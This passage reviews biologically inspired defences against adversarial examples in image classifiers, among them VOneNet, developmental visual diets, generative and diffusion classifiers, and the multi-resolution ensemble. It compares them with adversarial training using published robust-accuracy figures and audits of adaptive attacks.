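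Piekniewski and colleagues count adversarial examples among the failures of deep networks, but explain them differently from the blog post. Convolutional networks assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Piekniewski and colleagues argue that this assumption only crudely approximates the many ways an object's appearance can change while it remains the same object, and that the failures probably stem at least partly from the assumption. It can't be the whole cause, because the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with FGSM made no such assumption.

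The paper's three experiments test visual tracking, in which a system follows one object through a video. Piekniewski and colleagues chose this task because a one-year-old might manage it and because it doesn't depend on human categories. Their model performed as well as leading trackers or better. These results are evidence that it can handle shadows, blur and changing viewpoints, but they don't show whether it can resist attacks. A fair comparison would let an attacker slightly alter every frame to pull the model off its object, and do the same to a conventional tracker with the same limit on how much each frame can change.

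### Why feedback does not remove the gradient

A recurrent system shown a still picture x updates its internal state over and over:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, x).

Running the loop ten times computes the same function as a feedforward network of ten identical layers, each of which also receives the image. An attacker can write the loop out as those ten layers and backpropagate through them. The gradient for each pixel is the sum of its effects through all ten layers.

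Suppose a unit keeps half of its previous state at each step and adds a weighted sum of the pixels, so that hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + w · x. If it starts from zero, its state after ten steps is almost exactly 2(w · x). The loop has doubled the effect of both the picture and any perturbation to it. Feedback can help only if the loop learns to treat the object and the perturbation differently.

How the system learned also makes no difference to the attacker. Every function in Piekniewski's units is smooth, so an attacker can differentiate the trained model's output with respect to the input video, even though training never used that gradient. Piekniewski and colleagues note that other components could replace these units, including spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Pulses have no useful derivative, but an attacker could still use the usual workarounds for a missing gradient.

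Some loops do hide the gradient. If each of 20 passes halves it, only about a millionth remains. This happens in systems that settle into one of several stable states, where the effects of most small changes to the picture fade. A slight change to a picture near the border between two states can still make the system settle into the wrong one. An attacker can look for such changes by stopping the loop early or by attacking a simplified copy of the system.

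Predictive coding, a theory of how the brain uses feedback, has inspired a related design. *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) describes a network in which each layer predicts its input and passes on only the deviations from that prediction. The network learned to predict the movement of computer-generated objects, and its internal activity was useful for working out their properties. This design could help against attacks if the predictions fill in what an object ought to look like. But a perturbation is also a deviation from the prediction, so the layer will pass it on unless the network has learned to discount it.

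Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) tested feedback on image classification in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*. Their network repeatedly reconstructs its internal features from its current answer and revises the answer until it is consistent with the features. They reported considerably better adversarial robustness than in ordinary feedforward networks, which fits Piekniewski's prediction. But ordinary networks have almost no robustness at the standard perturbation sizes, so an adversarially trained feedforward network is a more demanding comparison.

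### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Other researchers keep the feedforward design and copy the brain's first processing steps. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) built VOneNet, which replaces the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and many of its cells respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle.

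The standard model of such a cell is a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

filter(u, v) = exp( −(u² + v²) / 2s² ) · cos(2πfu + φ).

Here u is the position across the stripes, v is the position along them, s is the size of the patch, f is how closely packed the stripes are, and φ shifts them sideways. A simple cell outputs the filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise. A complex cell outputs the square root of the sum of the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it responds to the stripes regardless of their exact position.

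VOneNet has 256 channels of each kind. Its designers drew the filters' angles, sizes and stripe widths at random from measurements of real cells, according to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024). The front end then adds noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in neurons. Training adjusts only the network behind these fixed filters, which *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes as an adaptation of current convolutional designs.

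Fixed filters might help because training can't adjust them to detect faint patterns that predict the labels. The noise might also mask very small perturbations. Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets outperformed their base networks by 18% and the best existing defences by 3% on a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with ordinary blur, noise and weather effects. Because the score mixes attacks with natural damage, it can't be compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench.

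The two kinds of robustness can conflict. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the filters for fine stripes makes such a network less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur. One group responded by combining several models of V1, each suited to a particular kind of attack or damage.

A front end can also make a network look more robust than it is. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), networks with an added convolutional front end, not modelled on the brain, resisted gradient attacks remarkably well. The cause was gradient masking, even though every component was differentiable. VOneNet's noise poses a further problem because it makes the gradients random. The 2024 work on pre-cortical vision avoided this by switching the noise off when it adapted VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet.

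### Training a network to match a brain

Researchers can also train a whole network to imitate brain recordings, rather than build in one stage of the visual system. The survey describes networks trained jointly to classify ImageNet photographs and to predict the responses of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex. Researchers hoped that learning these responses would also give the networks the monkey's robustness. These networks gave more weight to the important regions of a picture and less to noise.

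*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested whether networks trained to be robust also resemble the brain more closely, using nine adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench. It compared the models' internal evidence for one class over another, picture by picture, with the evidence in two later areas of the macaque visual system. The robust models were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary models were. They had also become much less similar to the ordinary models, so adversarial training had changed what they represented without making it more like what the brain represents.

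This is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that the units of robust networks were about as stable as a monkey's neurons, because two systems can be equally stable and still respond to different things. But it weakens the case for using resemblance to the brain as a guide to robustness, since nine networks became far more robust without that resemblance.

### Learning to see as infants do

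A baby's vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and it improves over months and years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development when training networks. They combined measurements of people's vision from birth to the age of 25 into a schedule for degrading the training pictures, severely at first and then less and less.

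For blur, they smooth each picture with a Gaussian filter whose width in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x),

where w is the width of the picture and x is visual acuity, with 1 for normal adult sight. On a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 at an acuity of 20/600, when the viewer must stand 20 feet away to see what an adult sees from 600, and about 0.3 for an adult. For colour, they mix the picture with a grey copy. For contrast, they split the picture into waves of different widths and delete every wave weaker than a threshold, which falls as the simulated child grows up.

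The idea is that a network that can't yet detect faint detail has to learn shapes, and may keep relying on them later. On cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% with ordinary training and 83% with a balanced version of the diet, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4.3 percentage points. A stronger version reached 90%, within the human range. Contrast mattered most. Varying contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages, the network relied less on shape.

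Under PGD, accuracy was 11% for the ordinary network and 39% for the one trained on the diet. But the attacker could change each value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness step and too small for an ordinary image file to store. RobustBench's budget for ImageNet is about 16 times as large, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is about 31 times as large. The diet made the network harder to fool with extremely small changes, but the experiment leaves open whether any of that advantage remains at the standard budgets.

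Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to black-box attacks, but these attacks used several kinds of random noise rather than a search for the network's weak points. The results therefore belong with those on blur and bad weather, where the diet also helped.

They compared the diet with adversarial training on the same network design. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks but worse against random noise. Under one kind of noise, the diet-trained network was about twice as accurate, and it needed less than a quarter of the training time. The diet may be the better choice for a camera that nobody is attacking, but it is not yet a substitute for adversarial training when someone is attacking the system.

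Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, give similar early training to networks that learn from unlabelled videos of objects. They also train the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames, because infants see a continuous world rather than shuffled photographs. In the full version, this early stage is the first 30% of training, and ordinary training on sharp, coloured pictures follows. The networks became better at recognising damaged pictures and at judging depth. The benchmark's ten datasets cover clean and damaged pictures, silhouettes, conflicts between shape and texture, and depth, but none involves a gradient attack.

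### Classifiers that model how pictures arise

A generative classifier learns what the pictures of each class look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes. It assigns a new picture to the class most likely to have produced it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built one in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, with a separate picture generator for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, the model searches each generator for the picture that best matches it, then compares the ten matches.

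A simplified version shows why this can be robust. Let d_A be the L2 distance from the image to the closest picture that the generator for the correct class can make, and d_B the distance for the closest rival. Moving the image by a length of ε changes either distance by at most ε. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

ε < (d_B − d_A) / 2.

If a handwritten 3 is 2 units from the nearest generated 3 and 5 units from the nearest generated 8, no change smaller than 1.5 units can make the model classify it as an 8. Ordinary classifiers have no comparable guarantee.

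Schott and colleagues attacked their generative model with many methods, including one they designed for it, and found it robust to changes measured in several norms. They also found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was highly susceptible to L2 changes, although it had seemed robust to them under PGD. When the generative model did fail, the altered digit often looked to people like something between its original class and the one the model chose.

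Photographs are much harder because a generator has to reproduce fur, grass and lighting, and its errors in these details can be larger than the difference between the classes. If the closest generated cat is 20 units away and the closest generated dog is 20.4, the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.2 units. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained generative classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their models were robust on MNIST, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10.

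Diffusion models revived the idea because they produce far better pictures. In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to the incoming picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model should restore a natural picture without it. Weili Nie and colleagues (2022) reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

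The method combines randomness with a long loop, both common causes of gradient masking. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked it again with a version of PGD that averages gradients over many random draws, and accuracy fell to about 47%. The defence kept some real robustness, but it takes a lot of computation because every picture has to pass through the diffusion model many times before it reaches the classifier.

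A diffusion model can also classify pictures itself. It tries to remove the noise from a picture once for each possible label, then chooses the label that gives the best result. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) reported 75.7% robust accuracy for such a system on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under attacks they had adapted to it, compared with 73.7% for the best adversarially trained network. But the system's designers produced this figure themselves, using a few hundred test images, and no standard leaderboard test applies to this kind of model. The computation per picture also grows with the number of labels, which is a much bigger problem for ImageNet's thousand classes than for CIFAR-10's ten.

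### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the boldest recent claim for a design inspired by biology. People see an object in many slightly different views, because their eyes constantly make tiny movements and they see it at many distances and degrees of sharpness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by making four copies of each CIFAR picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They added noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, enlarged the copies to the original size and gave all four to the network at once.

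They had also noticed that an attack that makes a network call a dog a car doesn't fully deceive its middle layers, whose features still resemble those of a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of many layers and let these classifiers vote. Averaging the votes would let an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident, so they devised a voting rule called CrossMax. Suppose three layers give these scores, and an attacker has captured the last one:

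| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 |
| Late, fooled | 0 | 20 |

The averages are 3 for "dog" and 8.7 for "car", so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest new score in each column, which is zero for both classes here, and takes the middle value of each column. "Dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −1, so CrossMax picks "dog", as do the two layers that the attack did not fool. For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a high-ranking value instead of the middle one.

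Without any adversarial training, they reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the records by 5 and 9 percentage points. When they altered pictures to fool the model, the changes looked like the target class to people. They hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

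Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested this claim independently. They first checked the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

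The model's random changes to each picture made the loss fluctuate, and CrossMax disrupted the gradient further. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed their attack on this simpler model, and transferred the result to the real one. They also averaged the gradient over up to 100 random draws. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 as they added each improvement to the attack.

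| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks on each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new. The tests used 100 pictures from each dataset, so the last figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claim.

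The first version of this audit reported accuracy close to zero because of a mistake in its attack. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and that each round measured its budget from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The total change could reach 160/255, which overwhelms the picture. The auditors acknowledged and corrected the error and added results from a second team. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

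Fort also reported that a stronger model, which combines 54 layers, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a properly limited attack. He called the figure preliminary, and it is less than half of what he and Lakshminarayanan first claimed. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained versions behind the highest claims because neither the models nor their training code was public.

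Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures, a house that the model now called a road and a sea that it called a mountain, and asked people to choose a class for each from a short list. Most agreed with the model. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and a short list encourages guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples made sense to a person and others didn't.

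The multi-resolution model's results count against the proposed hypothesis. Tsipras and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people can interpret. Attacks on the multi-resolution model also produced such changes, yet the model withstood attack on only about a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures. Recognisable objects in a model's gradients therefore don't show that the model is robust.

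### Adversarial training as the benchmark

Three approaches have results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, from both an early test and a stronger attack by other researchers.

| Approach | Early test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Diffusion purification | about 71% | about 47% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble, released version | 61.8% | 10.9% |

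Diffusion purification did slightly better than the first adversarially trained network, but by 2023 adversarial training had reached 70.7% using images generated by diffusion models. Diffusion models were thus more useful as a source of training data than as a filter in front of the classifier, and the resulting network needs only one pass per image. On CIFAR-100, the multi-resolution ensemble reached 13.6%, while the best adversarially trained model reached 44.8%.

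No comparable figures exist for the predictive vision model, VOneNet or the developmental diets, because their designers chose other tasks, datasets or budgets. The published tests therefore don't show whether adversarial training would beat them under equal conditions. Researchers have also put much less work into them. The adversarial training record came from years of tuning by many groups and a very large training run, while the predictive vision model was a prototype that processed images 96 pixels wide.

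Even if these systems proved more robust, most would be weak evidence against gradient descent, because they still rely on it. The developmental diets change only the order and quality of the training pictures. VOneNet fixes one layer and trains the rest in the usual way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a standard ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet. Diffusion models and the digit generators of Schott and colleagues also learn by gradient descent, and the digit model uses it again to search for the best match to each picture. Success by any of them would show that a different objective, different data or a different design makes networks robust, which is close to what the repair camp has argued.

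The predictive vision model departs furthest from standard deep networks. It has feedback throughout, uses no labels for most of its learning and sends no error signal across the whole network. Each unit still learns by stochastic gradient descent on its own prediction error, but Piekniewski and colleagues say that other learning methods could take its place. The design does depend on feedback and local prediction, and an equal test against an adversarially trained network would have to show that these features improve robustness.
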